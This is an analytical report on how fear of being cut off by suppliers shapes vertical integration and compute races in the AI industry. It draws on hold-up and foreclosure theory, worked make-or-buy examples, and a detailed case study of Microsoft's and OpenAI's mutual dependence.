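# Platform dependency and vertical integration as drivers of frontier AI compute races

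## The AI supply chain and the risk of being cut off

Platform dependency is a firm's reliance on another company for an input it cannot do without. In artificial intelligence (AI), that input is usually a processor, rented computing capacity or a trained model. The alternative is vertical integration, in which one firm owns two or more successive stages of production, such as chips, data centres, models and applications. Many of the companies that sell these inputs also compete with their customers, and several large buyers have started making inputs they previously bought.

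Firms may build their own source of supply because they fear losing their supplier at short notice. If this fear is the main cause, dependence on suppliers intensifies the AI race, a competition in which each developer's pace and spending depend on its fear of falling behind others. Each worried customer may then become another developer of frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the best capability available at the time) or another bidder for compute, the processing capacity that trains and runs them. There are also more ordinary explanations. Building may cost less than buying, the supplier may have no capacity left to sell, or the firm may have wanted to be a leading AI developer all along.

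### From chip to application

AI chips are made with machines that print circuits on silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones. TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, uses those machines to make chips that other firms have designed, and packages the chips with fast memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. Nvidia and AMD design standard AI processors, while Broadcom helps large customers design custom chips for their own use. Cloud providers, chiefly Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, fill data centres with these processors and rent out the capacity. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta train models on this capacity. Many developers sell access to their models through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to the model, and charge by use. Application firms use that access to build products,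 such as Harvey's assistant for lawyers and Cursor's tool for writing code.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) defines a firm as upstream of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work. The firm that receives them is downstream. A downstream firm's vulnerability depends partly on how many upstream firms could supply it. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026) compares the layers of the supply chain using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, four firms with equal shares score 2,500, and US competition agencies treat markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

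| Layer | Leading share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Most advanced lithography machines | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (top firm) | 4,174 |
| AI processors | 86% (top firm) | not available |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three) | 1,410 |
| Use of frontier models | 19% (top firm) | about 1,150 |

On these figures, a firm that loses its model supplier has about a dozen others to try, while a firm that loses its chip packager has almost none. But the bottom row probably makes the model market look more competitive than it is. Akimitsu took the shares from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models. Its users can switch models easily, unlike a company that has spent two years fitting its product to one model.

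Akimitsu also distinguishes two ways a dominant supplier can do harm, by raising prices and by cutting off supply. If an input makes up 1% of a product's cost, doubling its price raises that cost by only 1%, but losing the input altogether stops production. Gallium is the extreme case, because chips need only tiny amounts of the metal and China refines almost all of it.

Unlike gallium, model access is the largest cost for many applications, so its price hurts them long before anyone withdraws it. *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Harvey's gross margin fell from about 50% to about minus 50% by June 2026 because of what it paid for models. Its direct costs rose from roughly $50 to roughly $150 for every $100 of revenue. That was reason enough for Harvey to move away from its suppliers, and its margin turned positive again after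 it built its own model on Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, so its developer cannot withdraw copies already taken.

Few large AI firms keep to one layer of the supply chain. SpaceX, for example, is Anthropic's rival, supplier and customer. It took over Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026 and develops the Grok models, which compete with Anthropic's Claude. It also rents computing capacity to Anthropic, for about $3.1bn a month at full delivery, and to Google, for about $920m a month, according to *AI供应链大洗牌* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news site 中财网. In August 2026 it bought Cursor, which offers Anthropic's models to programmers. Two weeks later, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown promised to keep adding compute to support Cursor, according to *OpenAI 宣布将断供 Cursor 后，Anthropic 称继续增加算力支持 Cursor* (2026),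 from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

SpaceX is an unusually clear case of a common arrangement in which AI rivals do business with each other. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI brings its frontier models to rival Google Cloud* that OpenAI began bringing its models and its coding tool Codex to the cloud of Google, one of its main competitors, in October 2026. The best-known rivals in the industry have had such ties for years. Cen and colleagues searched public documents from November 2022 to October 2026 and found Microsoft and OpenAI linked by investment in all 48 months and by supply in 39. Anthropic and Google were linked in 44. These figures count reported relationships, so they leave out private contracts and do not measure the money involved.

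### Hold-up, ownership and foreclosure

Economists have studied for decades why a firm might own a supplier instead of contracting with one. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) makes the argument that bears most directly on dependence. It considers investments that are worth much more inside one relationship than outside it. A buyer can choose among suppliers before making such an investment, but afterwards it would lose much of the investment's value by leaving, so the supplier can demand better terms. Economists call this hold-up. Oliver Williamson, who developed a related theory in the same years, called the shift from many possible partners to one a "fundamental transformation". *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership* (Klein, 1988) later defended the argument using its most famous example, General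 Motors and the car-body maker Fisher Body.

Fine-tuning is a good example in AI. A firm that fine-tunes a model trains it further on its own data. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes legal-software firms that do this with OpenAI's models. The model provider contributes the base model and computing infrastructure, and the downstream firm contributes legal data and expertise. If the two stop working together, the firm keeps its data but has to repeat the tuning, testing and integration on another model. Suppose, with invented figures, that the tuned product earns $30m a year on the current model and would earn $10m on the next best one. The supplier could then raise its price by almost $20m a year and the firm would still do better to stay. That $20m is the "appropriable quasi-rent" described in the 1978 paper.

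Hold-up does not make integration inevitable. Klein and colleagues argue that as assets become more specialised, the cost of contracting rises faster than the cost of integrating, so ownership is the better choice when the investment is specific enough. Ownership also removes the risk that a supplier will cancel the contract. But they treat enforceable contracts as a real alternative, and a customer of a model provider can ask for a price cap or a long notice period before it invests.

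A contract cannot cover everything. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), Grossman and Hart distinguish specific rights, which the parties write down, from residual rights, which cover everything else. Listing every specific right is costly, so it can be better for one party to buy all the residual rights at once. They define ownership as the purchase of these rights, which let the owner decide whatever the contract leaves open.

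Anthropic leases data centres from SpaceX. SpaceX's prospectus put the price at $1.25bn a month through May 2029 and said either side could cancel, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors. By October 2026 the two firms had changed the terms. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) cites an Anthropic filing showing that neither side could give notice before January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other. Anthropic could bargain over specific rights such as price, term and notice, but SpaceX still owns the buildings and the chips. Once a notice period has run out, SpaceX alone decides whether the capacity goes to Anthropic, to Google or to its own Grok models.

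In Grossman and Hart's account, a firm that buys its supplier gains residual rights of control that the supplier loses, and this loss weakens the supplier's management. The firm should buy only if its own gain from control is larger than that damage. The theory can therefore explain why a customer that fears being cut off still does not buy its supplier, which matters in an industry where so much of a developer's value lies in staff who can leave. Patrick Bolton and Michael Whinston later extended this approach to buyers who compete for scarce supplies.

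In foreclosure, a supplier gives up sales to weaken a competitor, whereas in a hold-up it wants to keep selling at a better price. *A Primer on Foreclosure* (Rey and Tirole, 2007) defines foreclosure as a firm's use of market power in one market to restrict output in another. In the vertical form, the owner of a bottleneck input denies competitors full access to it. The classic objection, from Chicago School economists, is that the owner can usually earn more by selling to efficient rivals than by shutting them out.

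Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, works out when that objection fails for AI models. A single provider sells model access to application firms and also runs an application of its own. It chooses how good a service to give its rivals. In the model it treats them worse than itself when

α · m · S · [(1 − S) + s] > p · ρ · η / q

The left side is the profit from customers who move to the provider's own application. It grows with α, the part of an application's quality that comes from the model service, and with m, the provider's margin on its application; S is that application's market share and s is the share of each rival. The right side is the access revenue that the provider loses when rivals leave, where p is the price of access, ρ is the probability that a rival is active, η is how strongly that probability responds to quality of service, and q is the quality that rivals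 receive. A provider with a high margin on its own product and a low access price has the most reason to discriminate. It could do so without refusing anyone access, by slowing responses, tightening usage limits or reserving its newest model for chosen partners.

Besanson's AI example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which competes with tools that run on the same Anthropic API. The paper rates the incentive to foreclose as low in Anthropic's consumer business and elevated for Claude Code. That rating depends on parameter values that Besanson chose by judgment and on the assumption of a single provider. Coding tools can often redirect their requests to another developer in an afternoon, and in those cases η is high and the incentive is weaker.

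Actual refusals are hard to classify for the same reason. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would stop supplying Cursor, which SpaceX owned by then. OpenAI sells a competing tool, Codex, which fits foreclosure. But Slashdot's *OpenAI To Cut Off AI Models For SpaceX-owned Cursor* (2026) quotes a Reuters report in which OpenAI's stated reason was that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. Anthropic was also still selling to Cursor, so OpenAI's models were hardly a bottleneck. The supplier's motive may not matter much to the customer, since the service ends either way, but it matters for prediction, because a customer facing hold-up can pay more, while one facing foreclosure or a government's export ban may find that no price is high enough.

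### A make-or-buy example

An example with invented figures helps show how far the fear of being cut off can explain why firms build their own models. A firm pays $10bn a year for access to another company's model. Serving it costs the supplier $6bn, leaving a $4bn margin. The firm estimates a 5% chance each year of being cut off, and expects that to cost $20bn in lost sales and a hurried replacement. The expected loss is $1bn a year, so buying really costs $11bn.

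Building in-house would cost the same $6bn a year to run, plus a fixed yearly cost F for researchers, training runs and equipment, and would remove the exposure. The firm builds if $6bn + F is less than $11bn, so F must be below $5bn. A firm with no fear of being cut off would compare $6bn + F with $10bn and build if F were below $4bn. Fear of being cut off therefore changes the decision only when F is between $4bn and $5bn. Below that range, avoiding the supplier's margin is reason enough to build, and above it the firm keeps buying despite the risk.

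If the firm keeps an alternative supplier ready for $0.3bn a year, a cut-off would cost it $4bn instead of $20bn, and the expected loss would fall to $0.2bn. Buying would then cost $10.5bn (10 + 0.3 + 0.2), and the range in which the risk of a cut-off changes the firm's decision would shrink to between $4bn and $4.5bn.

| Fixed yearly cost F | No second source | With a second source |
|---|---|---|
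| Below $4bn | Builds, for the margin | Builds, for the margin |
| $4bn to $4.5bn | Builds, because of fear | Builds, because of fear |
| $4.5bn to $5bn | Builds, because of fear | Keeps buying |
| Above $5bn | Keeps buying | Keeps buying |

A second supplier also makes the firm much less sensitive to bad news. If F is $4.8bn, a firm with one supplier builds if it puts the yearly chance of a cut-off above 4%, while a firm with two builds only above 12.5%. A quarrel that doubled the perceived risk from 5% to 10% would therefore not lead the firm with two suppliers to build.

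A firm may start building its own model because its usage has grown, even if the risk of being cut off has not changed. Suppose that F is $6bn, so that the firm in the example keeps buying. If its use of the model rises until it pays more than $15bn a year, and the supplier still keeps 40%, the margin alone exceeds $6bn and building becomes worthwhile. If the firm had also begun to complain about its supplier, an observer might wrongly conclude that it was building because it feared being cut off.

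The example treats a 5% chance of losing $20bn as no worse than a certain loss of $1bn, which is reasonable for a company with large profits from other businesses but not for a start-up that the loss would bankrupt. The start-up would pay more than $1bn a year to be safe, so its range is wider, although it is also least able to afford F. The example also ignores the exposure that usually remains after building, since a firm with its own model still needs chips and data centres. If this new dependence carries an expected loss of $0.4bn a year, the upper limit without a second source drops from $5bn to $4.6bn.

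### Telling fear from other motives

Outsiders almost never know F, and they can see a firm's estimate of the risk only if someone wrote it down. They can still ask five questions about any firm that depended on a supplier and then built its own replacement, bought from another supplier or stayed with the one it had.

1. What substitutes existed? A firm with good alternatives had little reason to build out of fear. Alternatives on paper may not be enough, however. Anthropic has deliberately spread its compute across Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others, an analyst notes in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, but the same analyst distinguishes capacity under contract from capacity that has power and permits.

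2. Did anyone record the fear before the firm built? An email or a board paper from the time counts for more than an interview afterwards, when "independence" sounds better than "we wanted the margin". Risk warnings in share prospectuses count for little, since lawyers list every important supplier as a matter of routine. Silence is weak evidence too: executives have good reason not to put in writing that they distrust a partner they still need.

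3. Does the timing fit? A cut-off cannot cause a project that began before it, though the expectation of one can. Cursor was already offering Grok 4.5, built with SpaceX's AI division, in July 2026, the month before OpenAI's announcement, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, points out. Chips and data centres take years, so for them the search has to go back further.

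4. Would cost, shortage, product quality or ambition explain the step as well? Harvey is an example of cost. For shortage there are the start-ups that lease capacity from cloud firms and resell it to customers who want to run models. Some have begun to buy their own chips because they find it harder to line up enough capacity, according to The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips*. A shortage feels much like a cut-off to the firm that goes without, but no supplier has turned against it, and the pressure should ease when supply grows. Product quality was the reason that Cursor (2026) gave for joining SpaceX, whose processors would let it build stronger models that were also cheaper to run. Where several motives are present, fear matters to the outcome only if the firm would not have built without it.

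5. What did the firm build? A new frontier model adds a competitor to the race, and custom chips or data centres add to the demand for manufacturing capacity and electricity. A second source may add neither. Harvey's model belongs near this modest end, because Harvey started from parameters that a Chinese developer had already paid to train.

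## Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI's models

Microsoft built Copilot, the AI assistant in Excel, Outlook and its other products, on models from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. It has also invested about $13bn in OpenAI and rents computing capacity to the company. Since late 2025, Microsoft has been openly trying to build frontier models of its own. Its relationship with OpenAI is unusually well documented because a lawsuit, Musk v. Altman, made public years of Microsoft's internal emails and the sworn testimony of its chief executive, Satya Nadella. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and Microsoft, alleging that OpenAI had abandoned its non-profit mission.

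GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, read more than 200 of the documents and calls them a partial record because Musk's side selected them to support its claims. Musk argues that Microsoft protected its own interests at the expense of OpenAI's mission, so his lawyers had reason to choose documents in which Microsoft sounded worried about its position.

### Buying instead of building in 2019

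Microsoft initially had little fear of OpenAI or interest in it. OpenAI moved its research to Microsoft's cloud in 2016. A year later it wanted 10,000 servers to train a system that could play the video game Dota 2, and the Microsoft executive Jason Zander told Nadella that the cost made the deal "a non-starter". In early 2018 Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs" (the processors that train AI models).

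On 12 June 2019 Scott wrote to Nadella and Microsoft's co-founder, Bill Gates, about OpenAI. He had been "highly dismissive" at first, Quartz reports, but became "very, very worried" as he studied the gaps between Google and Microsoft in training models. Microsoft had able researchers in its search, vision and speech groups, but the deep-learning teams inside those groups were very small. Scott judged the company "multiple years behind the competition in terms of ML [machine learning] scale", according to Windows Central. Nadella replied the same day, copying in the finance chief, Amy Hood, and wrote that the email explained why he wanted to do the deal (*Thoughts on OpenAI*, Nadella and Scott, 2019).

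The email became public in 2024 through the US government's antitrust case against Google, two years before Musk's case went to trial. Confino (2024) credits the exchange with starting Microsoft's AI investment. However, the exchange reflected fear of a competitor. Microsoft had no model supplier to fear in 2019, and it took one on because it was losing ground to Google.

Before Microsoft depended on OpenAI, its co-founder Bill Gates argued for building in-house instead. Nadella said in a deposition that Gates was clear in "wanting us to just do our own". Nadella and Scott decided against this because they thought OpenAI's work on large language models was more promising than the other approaches of the time.

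In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1bn, with an option on a second billion, in exchange for exclusive rights to host OpenAI's computing and a commercial licence to its technology. It also gained a veto over major decisions at OpenAI, such as a merger or a change of structure, because these needed approval from limited partners who had contributed a majority of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85% of it. In Grossman and Hart's terms, Microsoft bought specific rights, while OpenAI kept the residual rights, including the right to decide whom it employed and who ran it.

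### The IBM comparison

By April 2022 Microsoft was preparing to invest another $10bn in OpenAI. In an email quoted by Digital Today, Nadella wrote to other executives, "I don't want to be IBM and have OpenAI be Microsoft". When IBM launched its personal computer in 1981, it used an operating system from Microsoft, then a small company, which remained free to license the software to other manufacturers. Over the following decade IBM lost control of the market to its suppliers.

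Nadella was describing a buyer whose own product becomes easy to replace while its supplier's does not. IBM never lost access to the operating system, and such a buyer can keep buying for as long as it likes, but on worsening terms. This is closer to hold-up than to a cut-off. A larger share of the supplier's profits would soften the effect of worse terms in a way that it would not soften a refusal to supply.

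Nadella explained his thinking in court in May 2026. According to GeekWire, he said that Microsoft was outsourcing much of its core intellectual property development and "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". He called the investment a "one-way door". Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, so it diverted scarce computing resources from its own AI teams.

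The "one-way door" resembles Williamson's fundamental transformation, but scarce compute also contributed to Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI's models. Each processor that Microsoft assigned to OpenAI was one that its own researchers could not use, so the more it invested in the partnership, the further its internal teams fell behind.

Nadella's email deserves more weight than his testimony. He wrote it before ChatGPT's release, with no lawsuit in view, whereas in court he was speaking for a defendant that wanted credit for taking a large risk. The two accounts agree, and the email very likely reflects a real worry about OpenAI as a supplier.

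Microsoft invested in OpenAI despite the dependence this created. In January 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent the board a memo projecting a return of $92bn on a cumulative investment of $13bn. A footnote described a 20% annual increase from 2025, which could roughly double the return within four years. Given the size of these potential gains, Microsoft chose to manage the dependence by contract. Nadella testified that he had wanted to secure access to the intellectual property from the partnership while Microsoft kept building its own knowledge.

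### The November 2023 crisis

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, called Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, but it had no board seat and nobody had consulted it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and several senior researchers had resigned by that night, and many more employees were threatening to follow.

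By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., to employ Altman and anyone who came with him. They could register it as soon as the state office opened on Monday. Microsoft estimated that absorbing OpenAI's staff would cost roughly $25bn, because it would have to match their pay and their unvested OpenAI shares. Nadella announced on Sunday that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team. He later said in a deposition that this was far from his preferred outcome, but that the worst would have been for the staff to join a competitor.

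The board reinstated Altman the following Tuesday, with new directors. Altman had consulted Microsoft about the candidates, and Nadella objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, who had sat on Amazon's board, because of their ties to competitors. In his testimony, Nadella called the affair "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. The American Bazaar reports that he also testified he had been very worried about a mass departure, which would have been "obviously bad for Microsoft".

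OpenAI never refused to supply Microsoft during those five days, but it might have collapsed, and a price cap or notice period would not have protected Microsoft against that. Microsoft's licence would probably have let it keep the existing models, but not the people who could build the next one. The $25bn estimate, almost twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, is a rare example of a customer putting a figure on the cost of replacing a supplier quickly.

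The hiring plan is also this case's clearest example of fear pushing a firm towards integration, and Microsoft dropped it as soon as OpenAI recovered. Four months later, in March 2024, Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman and a group of researchers from his start-up, Inflection, to run a new consumer AI unit. The timing is consistent with a decision to avoid being so exposed again, but the unit was also responsible for Copilot, which needed a leader anyway, and Microsoft's contract with OpenAI sharply limited what the researchers could build.

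### What the contract allowed

Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* that, until October 2025, Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI barred it from pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI) itself. AGI is usually understood as AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The agreement also capped the size of the models Microsoft could train, measured by the number of calculations used in training. "For a company of our scale, that's a big limitation," Suleyman told them.

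OpenAI's board could also end Microsoft's access to all later models by declaring that OpenAI had achieved AGI. Because Microsoft was not free to prepare a full replacement, this left it in a weak position and gave it good reason to want new terms, even if it had no wish to leave.

Microsoft got its chance in 2025, when OpenAI wanted to convert its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. The conversion needed Microsoft's approval under the 2019 veto, and a large investment led by the Japanese group SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing it by the end of the year. OpenAI (2025) published the resulting terms on 28 October. Microsoft may now pursue AGI alone or with other partners, and its rights to OpenAI's models and products, including models made after AGI, run through 2032. An independent panel of experts must verify any declaration that OpenAI has reached AGI.

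Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research, which the agreement defines as the confidential methods used to develop its models, last only until 2030 or until the panel verifies AGI, whichever comes first. Its rights to model architecture, trained parameters and the code for running and fine-tuning models last longer, because the agreement doesn't count these as research. These are what a company needs to run a model on its own machines, so OpenAI could find it hard to switch off the models Microsoft already uses, even if it stopped helping Microsoft.

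In April 2026 Microsoft announced an amendment that made its licence non-exclusive and let OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage through 2030, whether or not OpenAI reaches AGI, but the total is capped. GeekWire cites a report in The Information that puts the cap at $38bn.

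| Term | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models | Exclusive, but no new models after OpenAI's board declares AGI | Exclusive until AGI, and valid through 2032 in any case | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
| AGI research by Microsoft | Barred | Allowed | Allowed |
| Limit on Microsoft's training compute | General cap | Only for AGI work that uses OpenAI's intellectual property | No change announced |

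The remaining compute limit is also much looser. OpenAI said the thresholds were significantly larger than the systems developers were using to train leading models in October 2025.

These changes made Microsoft less likely to lose access to OpenAI's models and more likely to face the IBM problem. Microsoft can count on the models until 2032, but its competitors can now sell them too. For Copilot to offer something that competitors cannot, Microsoft has to add it to the models it licenses or make its own model.

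### Microsoft's own models

Microsoft was training its own models before the new contract. In May 2024 it was already working on MAI-1, a model with roughly 500 billion parameters, according to a report in The Information that techyes relayed. Scott responded that Microsoft would keep working closely with OpenAI while training models of its own. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood estimates that MAI-1 was trained on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 processors. Microsoft released a preview on 28 August 2025, two months before the contract changed, according to systems-analysis.ru's *MAI (Microsoft)* (2026).

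In April 2025 Suleyman told CNBC that it was cheaper to build models three to six months behind the frontier and let others go first. He may have believed this, but staying behind the frontier was also the only strategy that the contract permitted, and he described the contract's limits as a serious constraint after they ended.

On 6 November 2025, nine days after OpenAI published the new terms, Suleyman announced a team to develop superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people. He told Goldman and Kahn that a "self-sufficiency effort" had been under way for about a year, during which Microsoft was also seeking to extend its access to OpenAI's models to 2030. According to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*, he expected the team to take "a good year or two" to produce frontier models.

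Seven models followed on 2 June 2026, most of them for narrower tasks such as transcription, images and code. The flagship was MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Microsoft AI's technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), states that the model has about one trillion parameters, of which about 35 billion are active for any given piece of text. Microsoft trained the base model on roughly 8,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors, using 30 trillion tokens (fragments of text) in the main phase and 3.55 trillion in later ones.

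These figures allow a rough estimate of the compute. A common rule of thumb multiplies the active parameters by the number of tokens and then by six, because each parameter takes part in about six arithmetic operations per token during training:

6 × 34.7 billion × 33.55 trillion ≈ 7 × 10²⁴ operations

The estimate leaves out the reinforcement learning that came afterwards, in which the model improved by trial and error on tasks with checkable results.

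MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American school students, and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of realistic software engineering. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026) puts the software score level with that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In a blind comparison on 1,276 tasks, professional raters preferred the Microsoft model's answers to those of the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6. Microsoft did not train the model on the outputs of other developers' models, a technique known as distillation. The project therefore differed from Harvey's adaptation of Kimi K3, because Microsoft was learning to make the whole model itself.

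Newer models have come quickly. Microsoft AI (2026) announced MAI-Base-2 on 15 October, with 2.8 trillion parameters, 80 billion of them active. Suleyman told staff the same day that it outperformed the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and took a quarter of the compute to train, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), which relays a Business Insider report. The comparison measured how well the two base models predicted patterns in data, before the further training that turns such models into usable products. It is therefore good evidence that Microsoft can now do the most expensive stage of frontier development, but weaker evidence of how a finished product would compare.

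Suleyman also indicated that the comparison drew on technical information Microsoft held about OpenAI's models. Few customers can privately test their own replacement against the supplier's technology. The rights Microsoft negotiated to protect itself against dependence probably also help it compete.

On 17 November Microsoft released seven more models and advertised them largely on price. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) reports that MAI Code 2 reaches 98% of the coding quality of GPT-6.1 Sol for about 40% of the price, and 96% of the performance of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for 5% of the price. By then OpenAI had moved on from the GPT-5.6 generation that Suleyman had used for comparison a month earlier.

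### Fear, contract or cost

By July 2026, Microsoft had begun to replace OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with its own MAI models in some products. Wheatley (2026), in *Microsoft is reportedly ditching OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models*, relays a Bloomberg report that Microsoft had moved tens of thousands of prompts in programs such as Excel and Outlook to MAI models. Bloomberg's source, a person familiar with the company's strategy, said the reason was the cost of the leading models. Stan (2026), in *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps*, also cites data residency, the requirement that a customer's data stay in a particular country. The change was small, since OpenAI and Anthropic still served most of the many millions of prompts that Copilot handles each week.

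Cost is a plausible reason, although the savings probably differ between OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft has a licence to run OpenAI's models and no longer owes OpenAI a share of revenue, so with OpenAI, much of the saving would come from running a smaller model on fewer processors. With Anthropic, Microsoft could also avoid paying the company's margin.

Having Anthropic as a second supplier gave Microsoft less reason to build its own models out of fear of depending on OpenAI. But a second supplier can also become indispensable. Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies* notes that there appears to be no documented way to run Copilot Cowork, one of Microsoft's newer products, on anything other than Anthropic's models. The Stack interprets the June 2026 models partly as a way to avoid replacing a difficult dependence on OpenAI with a similar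 one on Anthropic.

The timing is hard to interpret because Microsoft set up its frontier team three and a half years after Nadella wrote down his worry in April 2022. The contract explains much of the delay, since Microsoft announced the team within days of the removal of the bar on building a substitute for OpenAI's models. But Microsoft had agreed to that bar, so it probably did not fear dependence above everything else, and it must have valued access to OpenAI's models more than the right to build a substitute.

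Microsoft also expanded its own work after a cut-off had become less likely. It had just secured OpenAI's models through 2032, and it owned roughly 27% of the company. That stake lets Microsoft recover part of anything OpenAI overcharges it, about 27 cents on the dollar if the whole overcharge becomes profit. If fear of losing access were the main cause, the effort should have been most urgent before October 2025, while an AGI declaration could still have ended the supply of new models.

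Suleyman expected full self-sufficiency to take several years, so Microsoft would have to start well before 2032 to be independent by then. The value of the licence also depends on what OpenAI produces, and it would be worth much less after another crisis like that of November 2023. Microsoft's statements fit this longer view. *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* lists "self-sufficiency across the entire stack", including Microsoft's own chips, among the principles behind the model. *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026) reports that Ali Farhadi, who leads the superintelligence team, describes self-sufficiency as a long-term mission.

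When executives talk about self-sufficiency, they may mean security or keeping the profit margin, and they have little reason to say which. The evidence that Microsoft acted out of fear of dependence is strongest for its contracts. That fear led it to bargain for intellectual property, and after 2023 it probably strengthened the case for an in-house effort. The evidence that fear led Microsoft to build its own models is weaker. Gates argued for building in-house before Microsoft depended on OpenAI's models, Copilot's growing use would have increased what Microsoft spent on suppliers' models in any case, and the reported reason for switching was cost. Microsoft would probably have built frontier models without the fear, though perhaps later.

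The models have done little to reduce Microsoft's financial dependence on OpenAI. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports from the quarterly filing that OpenAI generated $10bn of revenue for Microsoft in the quarter that ended in September 2026, about 11% of the company's total. That was more than Microsoft earned from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows PC licensing and Surface devices. Even if Microsoft replaced OpenAI's models in all its products, it would still depend on having OpenAI as a customer.

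## OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft's cloud

While Microsoft relied on OpenAI for models, OpenAI relied on Microsoft for the computing capacity to train and run them. From 2019 to January 2025, Microsoft had the exclusive right to build new capacity for OpenAI. OpenAI has since signed contracts with Oracle, Amazon, Google, CoreWeave and a SoftBank subsidiary. It may have done so to avoid depending on one powerful supplier, but it was also short of capacity, which would have been reason enough to look for other suppliers.

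### Changing suppliers before 2019

OpenAI started on Amazon's cloud, under a contract that gave it $50m of computing for $10m in committed funds. In August 2016, a month before the contract came up for renewal, Altman told Musk that he had negotiated a $50m donation of computing from Microsoft over three years. GeekWire quotes him complaining that Amazon had become difficult over terms and conditions, especially marketing commitments, and that its service "wasn't that good technically anyway". OpenAI gave up little by leaving, since Microsoft was offering the same amount of computing.

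A year later Microsoft turned down the Dota 2 project, and OpenAI took it to Google. Zander thought the publicity would help Azure but refused to "take a complete bath" for it. By January 2018 Microsoft executives knew that OpenAI's people had been visiting Seattle, where Amazon is based. Scott worried that they might "storm off to Amazon in a huff".

At this stage OpenAI could leave a cloud provider it was unhappy with. It gave up that freedom in July 2019 in exchange for Microsoft's first $1bn. According to The Edge Malaysia's *Microsoft relaxes data centre grip on OpenAI amid US$500b joint venture*, Microsoft received the exclusive right to build new computing infrastructure for OpenAI. Hood wrote at the time that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more from Azure revenue than from its capped return on the investment, so exclusivity was probably a large part of what Microsoft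 was paying for.

OpenAI came to depend on Microsoft for capital too. In 2022 the goal people inside OpenAI cited most was $100m of revenue, according to notes Murati took at the time. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott needed to see that figure to justify the next investment, of as much as $10bn. The need to satisfy Microsoft changed OpenAI's priorities, without any threat to its computing. OpenAI enlarged its sales team and built up its business with large companies.

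### The cloud terms from 2019 to 2026

Under exclusivity, OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent before any other company could build capacity for it. This changed on 21 January 2025, when OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced Stargate, a joint venture to build up to $500bn of data centres in the United States. Microsoft exchanged its exclusive right for a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer Microsoft each new contract for capacity and could go elsewhere only if Microsoft declined. Microsoft (2025) also "approved" OpenAI building extra capacity, mainly for research and training.

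A right of first refusal can discourage other suppliers from bidding, because a company might spend months planning a data centre for OpenAI only for Microsoft to take the contract. Microsoft gave up the right in October 2025, in the agreement that also allowed OpenAI to restructure, and OpenAI committed to buying another $250bn of Azure services. OpenAI could then buy capacity from anyone, but it still had to sell API access to its models through Azure alone, except to US national security customers.

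In April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider. New products still launch on Azure first, unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to. That may give Azure a head start, but Microsoft can no longer block sales through other providers.

| From | New computing capacity | Sales through other clouds |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft could refuse any other builder | Microsoft could refuse |
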